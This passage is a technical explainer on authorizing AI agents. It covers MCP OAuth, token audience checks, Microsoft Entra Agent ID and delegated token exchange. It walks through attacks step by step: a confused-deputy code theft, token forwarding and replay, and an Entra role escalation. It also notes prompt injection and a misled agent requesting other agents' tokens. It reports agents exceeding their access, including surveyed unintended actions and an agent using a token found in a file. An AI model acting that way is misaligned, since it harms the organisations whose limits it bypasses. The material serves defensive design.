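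The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) keeps authorization optional, and its rules cover only servers that clients reach over the web. A server on the user's own computer should take its credentials from its environment. In practice, that often means a key pasted into a settings file. GitGuardian found thousands of such keys in public code.

### Connecting to a server

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a contract in a company's document store, which has a remote tool server. The client, meaning the part of the agent's software that talks to the server, has never connected to it before. The connection then goes like this:

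1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with the status code 401 and points to a file that describes the server. It should also name the scope that the request needs, here `files:read`.
2. The client reads the file, which names the authorization server, and looks up how that authorization server works.
3. The client obtains or presents a client ID, which tells the authorization server what program it is.
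4. The client invents a random secret and opens the user's browser at the authorization server. Its request contains a fingerprint of the secret, the scope it wants and the address of the tool server.
5. The user logs in and consents. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code.
6. The client checks which authorization server the code came from, then exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. It may also receive a refresh token.
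7. The client repeats its first request with the access token attached. The tool server checks the token and answers.

The secret in steps 4 and 6 is part of PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Many clients run on the user's own computer, where they can't keep a permanent secret safe. With PKCE, a program that intercepts the code can't exchange it without the one-time secret. The client must stop if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

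The check at the start of step 6 is new in the July 2026 version. An agent may connect to many tool servers, and their authorization servers may belong to different organisations. A malicious authorization server could trick the client into sending it a code that an honest one had issued. Before opening the browser, the client therefore records which authorization server it chose, and it later compares this with the name that comes back with the code. But authorization servers don't yet have to include their name. If a server neither advertises that it includes its name nor includes it, the client skips the check. The Model Context Protocol project expects to require the name in a later version.

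### Identifying the client

Users need to know which program is requesting access before they can sensibly consent. In traditional OAuth, a developer registers an application with each authorization server in advance. The Model Context Protocol project considers this impossible at its scale, because any client may connect to any server.

The March 2025 version of the protocol recommended dynamic registration, in which a client registers itself automatically and receives an ID. This is convenient, but a stranger's program can also register, under any name. The July 2026 version deprecates this method, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), though deprecated features stay in the protocol for at least twelve months.

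Its replacement is a client ID metadata document, which became the preferred method in November 2025. The client's ID is a web address where its maker publishes a small file containing the client's name and the addresses to which an authorization server may send codes. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the authorization server fetches the file and checks that the ID inside exactly matches the web address and that the client's return address is listed. It then shows the client's name on the consent page. Someone else can copy the name but can't publish a file on the maker's website. An authorization server can accept clients from any website or only from those it trusts.

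This works less well for clients on a user's computer. They receive their codes at "localhost", the computer's address for itself, which other programs on it can also use. A malicious program could present a well-known client's ID and wait for the code there. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that the file can't prevent this alone. It requires authorization servers to display the return address and recommends an extra warning, but few users will understand the word "localhost".

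Dynamic registration can also make a tool server into a confused deputy. Suppose a tool server gives access to another company's calendar service, where it uses one fixed client ID for all its users:

1. A user connects through an honest client and consents at the calendar service. The service remembers that the user has approved the tool server's ID.
2. An attacker registers a client of their own with the tool server, giving a return address on the attacker's website, and sends the user a link.
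3. The user clicks it. The calendar service recognises the ID and skips the consent page.
4. The tool server completes the connection and sends a code to the attacker's website. The attacker exchanges it for access to the user's calendar through the tool server.

The calendar service has the user's consent for the tool server but can't identify the client using it. The protocol therefore requires a tool server in this position to ask the user to approve each dynamically registered client before forwarding the user to the other service.

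### The token and its four checks

Some access tokens are random strings, and the tool server has to ask the authorization server what they mean. Others are JSON Web Tokens, which contain readable fields and a digital signature. The following fields come from an invented token for the document store. (In a real token, the web addresses would be complete and the times would be in seconds since 1970.)

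| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | auth.docs.example | The authorization server that issued the token |
| `sub` | user-4821 | The user |
| `client_id` | assistant.example/client.json | The client acting for the user |
| `aud` | mcp.docs.example | The tool server that may accept the token |
| `scope` | files:read | What the client may do |
| `iat` | 10:00 | When the token was issued |
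| `exp` | 11:00 | When it expires |
| `jti` | 7f3a91 | A serial number |

The tool server makes four checks before it answers:

- **Signature.** The server verifies the signature with the authorization server's public key. If someone has changed `files:read` to `files:write`, the signature no longer matches.
- **Expiry.** The server rejects the token after 11:00.
- **Audience.** The audience is the one service for which a token is valid. The server looks for its own address in the `aud` field.
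- **Scope.** The server compares the scope with what the requested operation needs.

If either of the first two checks fails, or the token is for a different audience, the client has to get another token. If only the scope is insufficient, the server should return HTTP 403 and name the missing scope.

This token identifies the program as well as the user, so a server that records both can show an administrator which client sent a request. A GitHub personal access token identifies only the user.

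The June 2025 version made the audience check compulsory. Suppose the same authorization server issues tokens for the document store and for a little-used survey tool. An intruder in the survey tool collects a user's token and sends it to the document store. The token has a genuine signature and hasn't expired. If both services call their scope `files:read`, the document store can tell that the token was issued for the survey tool only by checking the audience.

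The client must name the intended tool server whenever it requests a token, even if the authorization server ignores the name. An authorization server that ignores it may issue tokens without a usable audience, the field that identifies which server a token is for. The tool server must then confirm in some other way that the token is meant for it, or reject the token. A developer may be tempted to remove this check because the rejected requests would then succeed.

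### Why the server can't pass the token on

Tool servers often depend on other services. The one for the document store might fetch files from a storage service and send foreign-language contracts to an outside translation company. The Model Context Protocol forbids attaching the client's token to these requests, though doing so could save a developer some work. Each request to another service needs a separate token, issued by that service's own authorization server.

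Suppose the developer ignores the rule. The user's client sends the sample token at 10:05, and the tool server forwards it, without the user's knowledge, to the translation company with the one contract the user wants translated. Until 11:00, anyone at the company who can see the token, including an intruder, can send it back to the tool server and read every document that the user can read. The token passes all four checks because it is a valid token for the tool server.

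If the tool server forwards the token to the storage service, the storage service can accept it only by ignoring its audience, which is the tool server. Any program that holds the token can then use the storage service directly, bypassing limits in the tool server's own code, such as a list of closed folders. If the tool server offers only searching and reading but the storage service can also delete, an agent that can read its own token may be able to delete files, depending on how the storage service interprets `files:read`, a scope that the tool server's developer invented.

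With separate tokens, the translation company receives a token that only allows translation requests, and the storage service receives one meant for storage. The tool server never forwards the client's token.

The drawback is that the tool server now holds credentials for other services. If it keeps a token for each user, it becomes a target like Context.ai. If it uses one powerful key for everyone, it has to enforce each user's limits itself, and a mistake in its code can show one user another's files. The protocol doesn't choose between these arrangements. It still left this second link to developers in January, as Stack Overflow (2026) noted, and the July version mostly does too. (Token exchange, in which a server trades the token it received for a narrower one, is one way to get the second token.)

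### Requests for more scope during a task

The user now asks the agent to save its summary beside the contract. That takes `files:write`, which the token lacks:

1. The tool server refuses the request with the code 403 and names `files:write` as the missing scope.
2. The client adds `files:write` to the scopes that it has already requested.
3. The client sends the user back to the authorization server to consent to the larger set.
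4. The client repeats the request with the new token. If the server keeps refusing, the client gives up after a few attempts.

The November 2025 version added support for this kind of incremental consent, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025), so the maker of a general-purpose agent has less reason to request every scope at the start. A client should begin with the scope named in the server's first refusal. If the refusal names none, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the basic scopes. If a developer has put all the server's scopes on it, new clients will request them all.

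Scopes accumulate under these rules. If $S_0$ is the set that the client first requested and $C_i$ is the set that the server named in its $i$-th refusal, then after $n$ refusals the client requests

$$S_n = S_0 \cup C_1 \cup C_2 \cup \dots \cup C_n.$$

This is because the server names only the permissions the current operation needs, so a client that requested just `files:write` could lose its permission to read. But the client's permissions then only grow, as they do on a GitHub token that a user keeps widening. The protocol doesn't require a client to start again with a narrower token for each task.

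A narrow first token gives some protection against prompt injection. If the contract contains a hidden instruction to overwrite another file, the agent's attempt fails and a consent page appears. A user who asked only for a summary may wonder why the agent needs write access. But the page shows the scope rather than the particular change, so a user who expects the agent to save something will probably agree. The protection also disappears once the user has granted `files:write` for a legitimate reason.

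An agent that runs without a user can't rely on someone noticing when it requests more scope. A client acting on its own behalf may make that request or stop, and the authorization server decides whether to grant it.

### When the company decides

In the standard procedure, each employee decides which AI client may reach which application, and the company may not know about it. Employees often log in to their work applications through a central system called an identity provider, but a connection that an employee approves between two applications bypasses it. The IETF's *ID JWT Authz Grant* (2026), a draft from the standards body responsible for OAuth, notes that such a connection isn't visible to the identity provider. The Vercel employee's grant to Context.ai was of this kind.

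Enterprise-managed authorization, an optional extension to the protocol, gives the decision to the company. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced in June that the extension was stable. It uses a method called Cross App Access, whose central element is the identity assertion grant. This is a signed statement from the identity provider that a certain client may act for a certain user at a certain application. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* sets out the procedure:

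1. The employee logs in to the AI client through the company's identity provider. The client receives an ID token, which proves who the employee is.
2. The client sends the ID token to the identity provider and asks for an identity assertion grant for one application.
3. The identity provider applies the administrator's policy, which may depend on the employee's group or role. If the policy doesn't allow the connection, the client gets nothing.
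4. Otherwise, the identity provider returns the signed grant.
5. The client presents the grant to the application's authorization server, which checks it and issues an ordinary access token.
6. The client calls the tool server with the access token, and the server makes the same checks as before.

| | Consent by each employee | Decision by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a connection | The employee, one server at a time | An administrator, for groups or roles |
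| What the employee sees | A consent page for each server | A single login |
| Record at the identity provider | None | Every approved connection |
| Which account the client uses | Possibly a personal one | The work account |
| How to end access | Revoke it at each service | Remove it at the identity provider |

The application's authorization server has to check the grant carefully, because no user is present to notice a mistake. Anthropic requires it to compare the issuer's whole web address with the one the customer registered. Claude can issue these grants itself, and its issuer addresses for different customers differ only at the end, so a server that compared only the first part would let in other companies' users. The server must also refuse a grant it has seen before, so that a thief can't reuse a copy.

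Removing an employee's access immediately stops MCP clients from getting new tokens for that employee, but Anthropic warns that existing access tokens stay valid until they expire, as they do at AWS. The Model Context Protocol project's claim that removal takes effect "immediately across all MCP clients" is therefore true only of new tokens.

The arrangement also concentrates access. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth for connectors* described how Claude keeps a long-lived refresh token from the identity provider and uses it to request new grants. A thief who could use that token could request access to every application approved for the employee it was issued for. When Claude issues the statements itself, a feature still in beta in November, the application trusts Anthropic both to send the request and to vouch for the user.

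Central approval alone doesn't stop employees from granting access the way the Vercel employee did, because an application may still accept ordinary consent. The company also needs a separate control, such as Google's setting that blocks unreviewed applications.

The convenience also brings risk. Asana, Atlassian, Figma and Linear were among seven services that supported the extension at launch, according to the Model Context Protocol project. If an administrator enables all seven for a department, every employee's agent may be connected to all of them from the first login, even if the employee needs only one. Under individual consent, an agent couldn't reach a service that its user had never connected. An agent with seven connections is more likely to combine private data, a stranger's text and a way to send information out.

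A company's identity provider controls whether a client may connect, but the application sets the permissions on the token it issues. Atlassian, for instance, checks the identity provider's statement and then issues its own token with its own scopes.

### What deployed servers require

For many servers, the largest of these questions is whether they check their callers at all. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a survey of remote MCP servers on the public internet. They found 28,715 candidates in Shodan and FOFA, two catalogues of internet-connected machines. They then used a program to try connecting to each one and confirmed 7,973 live servers. In a random sample of 100 of these, only one was not an MCP server.

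| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A static token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Among servers that authenticate their callers, only 116 more use OAuth than static keys, though Zhou and colleagues call OAuth the dominant method. Almost half of these servers therefore use static keys, which have none of the protocol's arrangements for consent or audience.

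The 40% figure is probably less alarming than it sounds. The researchers examined a random sample of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, telephone numbers and addresses. The survey also counted each combination of internet address and port separately, so a company that runs ten copies of a server may be counted ten times. It missed servers inside company networks, which may be better or worse protected.

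The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found 325 flaws. Every server had at least one, and 96.6% had flaws in dynamic registration. These 119 aren't typical of all OAuth servers, because the researchers chose only servers that offered dynamic registration and had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls. The finding still supports the decision to deprecate dynamic registration. The survey appeared before the July 2026 version, so it can't show whether the new rules have helped.

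### How fine the scopes are

A server can follow every authorization rule in the protocol and still give an agent far too much access. The protocol specifies how a client requests a scope and how a server tells the client which scope is missing, but each server's developer decides what the scopes are. Suppose the document store holds 2,000 documents in 40 folders of 50, and users can read, change, delete or share each one. The agent still has to summarise one contract.

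| Scope that the server offers | What it covers | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| `files` | All four operations on every document | 8,000 |
| `files:read` | Reading every document | 2,000 |
| `files:read:contracts` | Reading one folder | 50 |
| A scope for one document | Reading the contract | 1 |

All four tokens would have the correct audience and a valid signature. The Model Context Protocol lets a server work out the necessary scope from the details of a request, so a developer could implement the folder-sized scope in the last row. But an agent that had to search all 40 folders this way might interrupt its user for consent 40 times, whereas with `files:read` the user consents once. The protocol's guidance warns developers about frequent interruptions.

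A developer can keep a broad scope and add finer checks in the tool server's code, for example by asking the user to pick folders when they connect. The protocol doesn't require these checks, and the scope's name doesn't show whether the server makes them. The protocol allows both Railway's three broad OAuth roles and a scope that only permits adding a domain.

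## Accounts made for agents: Microsoft Entra Agent ID

The token that an MCP client presents can identify the program that sent the request, but a company may run fifty agents on the same program. Microsoft addresses this by giving each agent its own account. Many companies keep their employee and software accounts in Microsoft's Entra ID directory, and Entra Agent ID adds account types made for agents. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*, a set of project notes, dates the general release to 1 May 2026.

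### The blueprint, the agent and the people responsible

A company's own area of Entra ID is called its tenant. Microsoft calls a program's account in the tenant a service principal, and an agent identity is a special kind of service principal. It has an identifier and permissions, but Microsoft says it has no credentials of its own.

The credentials belong to a blueprint, the template from which a company creates agents of one kind. In Microsoft's example, five sales teams each have a sales assistant with its own agent identity, and all five identities come from one blueprint. According to Microsoft, a blueprint acting on its own behalf can only create and remove agent identities in the tenant. It also obtains tokens for those identities.

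Some systems accept only user accounts, so an agent that needs a mailbox, for example, can have a second account that looks like an employee's. Microsoft calls this the agent's user account, and each one belongs to exactly one agent identity.

Every blueprint and agent identity must have a sponsor at creation, a person or group who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. A separate role, the owner, manages settings and credentials. Owners are optional, so an agent can have a sponsor but nobody assigned to maintain it.

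### Two ways to obtain a token

Suppose a company has an agent that checks invoices. At night it looks for duplicates, with no user present. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* gives the steps for this kind of work:

1. The agent's software authenticates as the blueprint and names the agent it wants to act as.
2. Entra ID returns an intermediate token, which is good only for the next exchange.
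3. The software presents this token as the agent and names the service it wants to use.
4. Entra ID checks that the agent belongs to the blueprint, and issues an access token for that service.

During the day, employees ask the same agent about invoices in a chat window. It can then act on behalf of whoever is asking, as Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes:

1. The employee signs in to the chat application, which receives a token with the blueprint as its audience.
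2. The chat application sends this token to the agent's software.
3. The software obtains an intermediate token as before.
4. It sends both tokens to Entra ID, which checks that the employee's token was meant for this blueprint and that the intermediate token names one of the blueprint's agents.
5. Entra ID issues an access token for the invoice system, with the employee as its subject and the agent as the client.

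The first procedure uses application permissions, which an administrator grants to the agent. The second uses delegated permissions, which let the agent use part of the employee's access. If $R$ is the set of application permissions, $D$ the set of delegated permissions and $A(u)$ what user $u$ may do, then

$$P_{\text{own}} = R, \qquad P_{\text{user}} = D \cap A(u).$$

An agent can have much wider access when it acts on its own than when it acts for a user. Suppose the invoice system holds 12,000 invoices and an employee in one branch may read 200 of them. The agent can read at most those 200 on her behalf, but it needs all 12,000 for its nightly check. The same software can request either kind of token, so a programming mistake could make it use the nightly check's token to answer her question and show her another branch's invoices. The invoice system would treat this as a valid request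 from the agent.

An agent with a user account adds one more exchange to the chain. Microsoft lists what each resulting token contains:

| | Agent's own work | On behalf of a user | Through the agent's user account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent identity | The user | The agent's user account |
| Client | The agent identity | The agent identity | The agent identity |
| Field with the permissions | `roles` | `scp` | `scp` |

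An administrator approves an agent identity's permissions beforehand, usually on the blueprint, from which the agent inherits them. Users can't approve these permissions on a consent page, so they don't have the choice that the Vercel employee had when connecting Context.ai. But if the tenant lets users consent to applications, an employee may still be able to bring in an outside company's blueprint by consenting to it. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* says that an administrator can't switch off consent for agents without also switching it off for ordinary applications.

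### Telling agents from people in the logs

Entra ID's audit log records changes to the directory, such as a new account or a new password. Each entry has an `agentType` property, which is `notAgentic` for a person or an ordinary program and has separate values for a blueprint, an agent identity and an agent's user account. A second property identifies the blueprint. The sign-in log has an "Is Agent" filter, so an investigator can list everything one agent signed in to on a given day without guessing which of an engineer's sign-ins were the agent's.

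When an agent works on behalf of a user, the service it uses may log only the token's subject, which is the user. Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data, also keeps an activity log, but it lists agents as applications and agents' user accounts as users. Microsoft tells administrators to find the agents by matching these entries against the sign-in log.

Like AWS's labels, these records miss an agent that runs commands under an engineer's existing login, so the log for the agent's own account stays empty.

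### Access rules for agents

Conditional Access is Entra ID's system of rules for issuing tokens. A company can require a second login factor from people, but an agent can't provide one. If Entra ID flags an agent working under its own identity as risky, the only control Microsoft offers is to block it. A rule can apply to particular agents or to every agent made from a blueprint, including those made later.

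Companies have to write these rules. Microsoft warns that Entra ID grants every token request from an agent by default unless a policy blocks it. The token still carries only the agent's permissions, so the default matters most when those permissions are too broad.

Microsoft lists several kinds of request that a rule for agent identities misses:

- When an agent acts on behalf of a user, the user is the subject, so only rules for users apply.
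- An agent's user account needs its own rule. A rule for "all users" doesn't include it, and neither does a rule for the blueprint.
- An agent that presents an API key to a service never asks Entra ID for a token, so no rule applies. The token that the PocketOS agent found in a file would have worked just as well if the agent had had an Entra account.

If an administrator blocks all agent identities in an emergency, the invoice agent may therefore still answer employees' questions in the chat window. To stop agents completely, Microsoft tells administrators to use three policies covering agent identities, agents' user accounts and users who sign in to agents.

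### Disabling one agent or all of its kind

An administrator can also disable a single agent identity, which leaves the other agents working, or disable the blueprint, which stops all its agents from authenticating.

In a promotional post, Microsoft claims that disabling a blueprint "instantly shuts down all associated agents". That is probably too strong because, as at AWS, a token the agent already holds may work until it expires. Some services recheck access almost immediately after certain events, while others recheck it only when the agent needs a new token. The sample token in Microsoft's documentation is valid for 29,100 seconds, or just over eight hours. Real tokens may have shorter lifetimes, but an agent that is deleting files can do damage within minutes.

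### One agent from creation to deletion

Suppose that Ana, a developer, builds the invoice agent for Ben, who runs the accounts department.

**Creation.** Ana has the Agent ID Developer role, which lets her create a blueprint. She becomes its owner and names Ben as sponsor. If she had named nobody, Entra ID would have made her the sponsor. An administrator approves permission to read invoices, and the blueprint creates the agent identity.

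**Change of owner.** A year later Ana moves to another company. The agent keeps working because its access never depended on her account. This is convenient, but it is also why companies lose track of such agents. An existing owner or someone with the Agent ID Administrator role has to add her successor, Chloe, according to Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*. If Ana was the only owner and nobody added Chloe before she left, an administrator must do it. Ben's departure would be easier to handle because Microsoft provides workflow templates that notify his manager and any other sponsors and transfer the sponsorship.

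**Retirement.** The company buys new accounting software and no longer needs the agent. Ben disables it first, in case some monthly report still relies on it. He can't switch it back on himself. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that Microsoft has reserved this for owners and administrators since September. After a month without problems, Chloe deletes the agent. Entra ID keeps it in a recycle bin for 30 days, then removes it permanently. If Chloe deletes the blueprint instead, a background task deletes all the agents made from it.

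Deleting the agent doesn't cancel keys that other companies issued. If Ana gave the agent a key for an outside currency service, Chloe has to find that key and revoke it through that service.

If Ben forgets the agent, it may keep its access for years. GitGuardian found that most secrets it confirmed in 2022 still worked in 2026, which gives some idea of how often people forget. According to a summary in Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a preview policy in Entra ID warns the owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. Administrators have to turn it on. A forgotten agent would still have access for three months, but the company would then have a year to discover that it still needed the agent before the policy deleted it.

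### Workload identity and SPIFFE

The blueprint still has to prove its own identity to Entra ID. Microsoft prefers that it use a managed identity, which is Microsoft's form of workload identity. The cloud platform running the software confirms the software's identity and supplies short-lived credentials, so developers have no long-lived secret to store or leak. The blueprint could instead use a password in a settings file, but Microsoft advises against that in production.

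SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for doing this on machines from any supplier. Its best-known implementation, SPIRE, works roughly like this:

1. An administrator registers a name for the invoice program, such as company.example/finance/invoices, with features that identify the program. These might be the machine it runs on and the fingerprint of its software image.
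2. A helper on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on.
3. The invoice program asks the helper for an identity. It presents no password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, and compares the answer with the registered features.
4. If they match, the program receives a certificate or signed token containing its name. By default a certificate lasts an hour, and the helper renews it.

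An expired certificate is useless to a thief who copies it. But SPIFFE identifies a running program, and the check in step 3 doesn't consider what the model inside that program has been told, so an agent that has read a malicious invoice gets the same certificate as before. SPIFFE also leaves the services that accept the certificate to set permissions.

Google Cloud builds its agent identities on SPIFFE. Each agent on its managed platform gets its own SPIFFE name and certificate, and Google ties the agent's access tokens to that certificate, so a copied token alone is of little use. Administrators grant permissions to the agent's name as they would to an employee's. AWS's AgentCore Identity also gives each agent a workload identity, but it focuses on access to outside services, keeping OAuth tokens and API keys in a vault and releasing them to the agent they belong to. Developers no longer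 have to put a GitHub token in a settings file, but the vault becomes a valuable target, as Context.ai's store of tokens was. Microsoft focuses more on the people responsible for the agent, requiring sponsors and setting rules for who succeeds them.

### A flaw in the agent administrator's role

Microsoft built agent identities on service principals, and this caused a serious mistake. The Agent ID Administrator role is meant for managing agents. Researchers at Silverfort, which sells identity security, found that its holder could also take over ordinary programs' accounts, as they report in Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*. The attack took three steps:

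1. Someone with the role made themselves the owner of a service principal that had nothing to do with agents.
2. As owner, they added a new password or certificate to it.
3. They signed in as that program, with all its permissions.

If the program had high privileges, the attacker could then become a Global Administrator, with full control of the tenant, according to ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026). The danger is limited because the attacker needed to have the role first. But a company might have given the role out freely, thinking it covered only a few experimental agents.

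Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft had fixed it in all its clouds by 9 April. The role can no longer assign owners to service principals that aren't agents, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that an attempt now produces a "Forbidden" error. The fix doesn't undo earlier changes, so companies still have to check their audit logs for unexpected owners and new secrets. The problem was an administrator role with too much power, contrary to the headline of SC Media's *Microsoft patches Entra ID bug that let AI agents escalate privileges*, and an attacker could have abused that role even in a tenant with no agents.

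### Whoever controls the blueprint

The same weakness exists by design one level down. Agents have no credentials, so anyone who can use a blueprint's credential can obtain tokens for every agent made from it. Compass Security (2026), a firm that tested the system, makes this point, as does Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent Id* (2026). If a blueprint $b$ has agents $1$ to $n$, its credential is worth at least

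$$P(b) = P_1 \cup P_2 \cup \dots \cup P_n.$$

Suppose forty departments each have an agent that can read only that department's folder. An administrator who reviews any one agent's account sees a narrow permission. But someone who adds a password to the agents' shared blueprint can read all forty folders, and the forty accounts look the same as before.

The risk is greater when a software company publishes one blueprint for all its customers. Datadog points out that an attacker who can add a credential to such a blueprint can reach the blueprint's agents in every customer's tenant. With 300 customers and five agents each, that is 1,500 agents. A customer can disable its own agents, but it doesn't control who at the software company can add a password.

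The agent may also be able to use the blueprint's credential. In both procedures, the software names the agent it wants to act as when it requests the intermediate token. A misled agent that can run commands where that software runs could name another agent instead. A managed identity doesn't prevent this, because the platform authenticates any software that runs there. The software that requests tokens should therefore run in a separate process that the agent can't control, and should let each agent request only its own tokens.

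Using more blueprints limits the loss. A company could put agents that read payroll on one blueprint and agents that book meeting rooms on another, though it would then have more credentials to manage. Entra ID itself still signs every token, whichever blueprint an agent uses, so a failure there affects everything at once. Any system with a central issuer has this problem, including SPIRE's server and the identity providers in enterprise-managed MCP. Companies accept the risk because one well-guarded issuer is easier to defend than thousands of keys in files, which seems right.

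### A separate account can still have too much access

Microsoft, which sells Entra Agent ID, wants companies to give agents unique identities, as they do for users, applications and devices. Its argument is sound. If Kiro had had its own account at Amazon, an administrator could have removed its permission to delete without changing the engineer's.

Somebody still has to remove such permissions. In a 2025 survey by SailPoint, another seller of identity software, 80% of companies said their agents had taken unintended actions, and 39% said agents had accessed systems they weren't supposed to. SailPoint benefits from alarming answers, and "unintended" can cover a trivial slip. Still, the systems these agents got into had presumably accepted their credentials, so the credentials probably allowed more than the companies meant to approve. Giving the agents new accounts with the same permissions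 would not have prevented the access, only logged it under a different name.

According to Microsoft, Entra ID blocks agents from receiving many of the most powerful roles and permissions, such as permission to manage all the tenant's applications, even if an administrator tries to grant them. This protects the directory better than it protects the company's ordinary data, because a general list of forbidden permissions can't account for what each agent needs. Permission to read every invoice, for example, may be far too much for a particular agent.

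A separate account can widen an agent's access. An agent acting for the branch employee can read 200 invoices, while the same agent under its own identity can read 12,000. On-behalf-of tokens are usually better for work that a user requests, because they keep the user's limits and still identify the agent. They give less protection when the user is a senior administrator, who has few limits. Giving an agent its own permissions makes most sense for unattended work, where the alternative is to leave an employee's account logged in overnight.

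Inheritance makes it easy to grant too much. When an administrator approves an inheritable permission on a blueprint, every agent in the tenant made from that blueprint receives it. If one of the five sales assistants needs to change contracts, the quick solution is to approve the permission on the blueprint, which lets all five change contracts. Granting it only to the assistant that needs it takes no more skill, but the administrator has to know which one that is.

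## Passing authority from user to agent to sub-agent

An agent with its own account can hand part of its work to other agents. Suppose Nora asks one agent, the planner, to book a weekend in Lisbon for no more than $2,000. The planner buys flights for $1,100 on a booking site that stores her card. It then gives the hotel search to a search agent and the hotel payment to a payment agent, both run by other companies that Nora has never heard of. When the payment agent asks the booking site to charge her card, the site has to determine whether she allowed the charge, and up to what amount.

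In a holiday example, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) recommends authorising the agent to buy from particular booking services, which store the user's card and enforce a spending limit. Nora could instead give the planner her card number and tell it to stay within budget, but the paper advises against this because the limit would then be only an instruction to a model.

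### Impersonation and delegation

*RFC 8693*, the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If the payment agent impersonates Nora, the booking site can't tell the agent from her. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows that it is acting for her.

The standard allows impersonation tokens to be limited to a narrow scope, a short lifetime or a single use, so the payment agent may be able to do no more with one than with a delegation token. But the site's log would show only Nora, just as if the agent had used her account.

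In a token exchange with delegation, the planner obtains a token for the payment agent like this:

1. The payment agent gives the planner a token that proves the payment agent's identity.
2. The planner sends this to the authorization server as the actor token, together with the access token it holds for Nora, which is the subject token. It names the booking site as the audience and asks for permission to pay for hotels.
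3. The authorization server authenticates the planner, validates both tokens and applies its own policy.
4. If it accepts the request, it issues a new access token, which the planner passes to the payment agent.

| Field in the new token | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | Nora | Nora |
| `act` (actor) | None | The payment agent; inside that, the planner |
| `aud` (audience) | The booking site | The booking site |
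| `scope` | Pay for hotels | Pay for hotels |

One `act` field can contain another, so a token can list the whole chain of agents. Under the standard, services are supposed to base their decisions on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. An investigator can use the list afterwards, but the site isn't supposed to refuse a payment because the planner is untrusted.

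The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one or to name the actor. The authorization server decides both. A careless request can also cover too much, because every scope applies at every service the request names. If the planner asks for permission to search and pay at both the booking site and a restaurant service, the token allows four combinations of action and service, but the payment agent needs only one. Jones and colleagues also warn against skipping the authentication in step 3, because anyone with a stolen token could then exchange it for others.

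Token exchange works best when one authorization server handles every request. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources in *AI Identity* and concluded that OAuth handles a single hand-over of authority well but lacks a way to chain several.

A token like this is also tied to a single user. In the OpenID Foundation's white paper, South imagines a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent can read salaries because the finance chief can, and it may repeat them to everyone in the channel. It would be safe if it used only the permissions that all $n$ members share, $A(u_1) \cap \dots \cap A(u_n)$, but South reports that agents have no standard way to compute this set.

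### A token for the user, the agent and the agreement

South and colleagues propose that a service should be able to verify the user, the agent and the agreement between them separately. Their design builds on OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that lets people log in to one service with an account from another. For Nora's trip it would work like this:

1. Nora logs in to an identity provider and receives an ID token, as in an everyday login.
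2. She registers the planner with the provider, which issues an agent-ID token for it. The planner's maker could do this for her in the background.
3. Nora signs a delegation token. It contains fingerprints of the other two tokens and sets out what the planner may do and when its authority ends.
4. The planner presents the tokens to the booking site. The site verifies them and applies the limits.

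Nora signs the delegation token herself instead of clicking a consent button, which gives the site evidence that she agreed to the limits. But most people don't manage a signing key, so their software would have to keep one for them, and they would have to trust it to sign only what they had approved.

The agent-ID token can also describe what the agent can't do. In one example, a doctor's agent that reads only text logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's access. The agent recommends a diagnosis without seeing a specialist's video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end. If the token had shown that the agent couldn't process video, the portal could have prompted a person to watch it.

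*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes standard fields for such information. Its sample token, which lasts 24 hours, names the model, the purpose and the user who delegated the work. It also lists three capabilities: reading email, drafting email and viewing a calendar. Such a list protects the user only if services refuse requests that go beyond it.

Signed limits could also matter in a legal dispute. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be responsible for what someone acting for them reasonably appears to be allowed to do. If the payment agent booked a $3,000 suite, the hotel might argue that it had no reason to doubt that Nora wanted one. That argument is weaker if the booking site could have read her limit in the token. South and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how courts will apply the doctrine to AI agents.

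They also list drawbacks of their own design. Nora may have to authorise her agents separately at each service, and the identity provider can track which services the agents use.

When one agent hands work to another, South and colleagues propose that the second agent restate its limits in a structured form. The planner might write, "Pay for the hotel we chose, but don't go over $900." The payment agent would reply with the hotel, the operation and the maximum amount for Nora or the planner to approve. This catches misunderstandings, but a dishonest agent can restate the limit correctly and then ignore it, so the booking site still needs a limit it can check.

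### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

Attenuation means narrowing the permissions each time authority is passed on, so that they can never grow. If $P_0$ is what Nora may do on the booking site, $P_1$ what the planner may do and $P_2$ what the payment agent may do, then

$$P_0 \supseteq P_1 \supseteq P_2.$$

An authorization server can enforce this rule by checking every exchange. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose holder can narrow its permissions without contacting anyone. The service accepts a request only if it satisfies every restriction, called a caveat, in the token.

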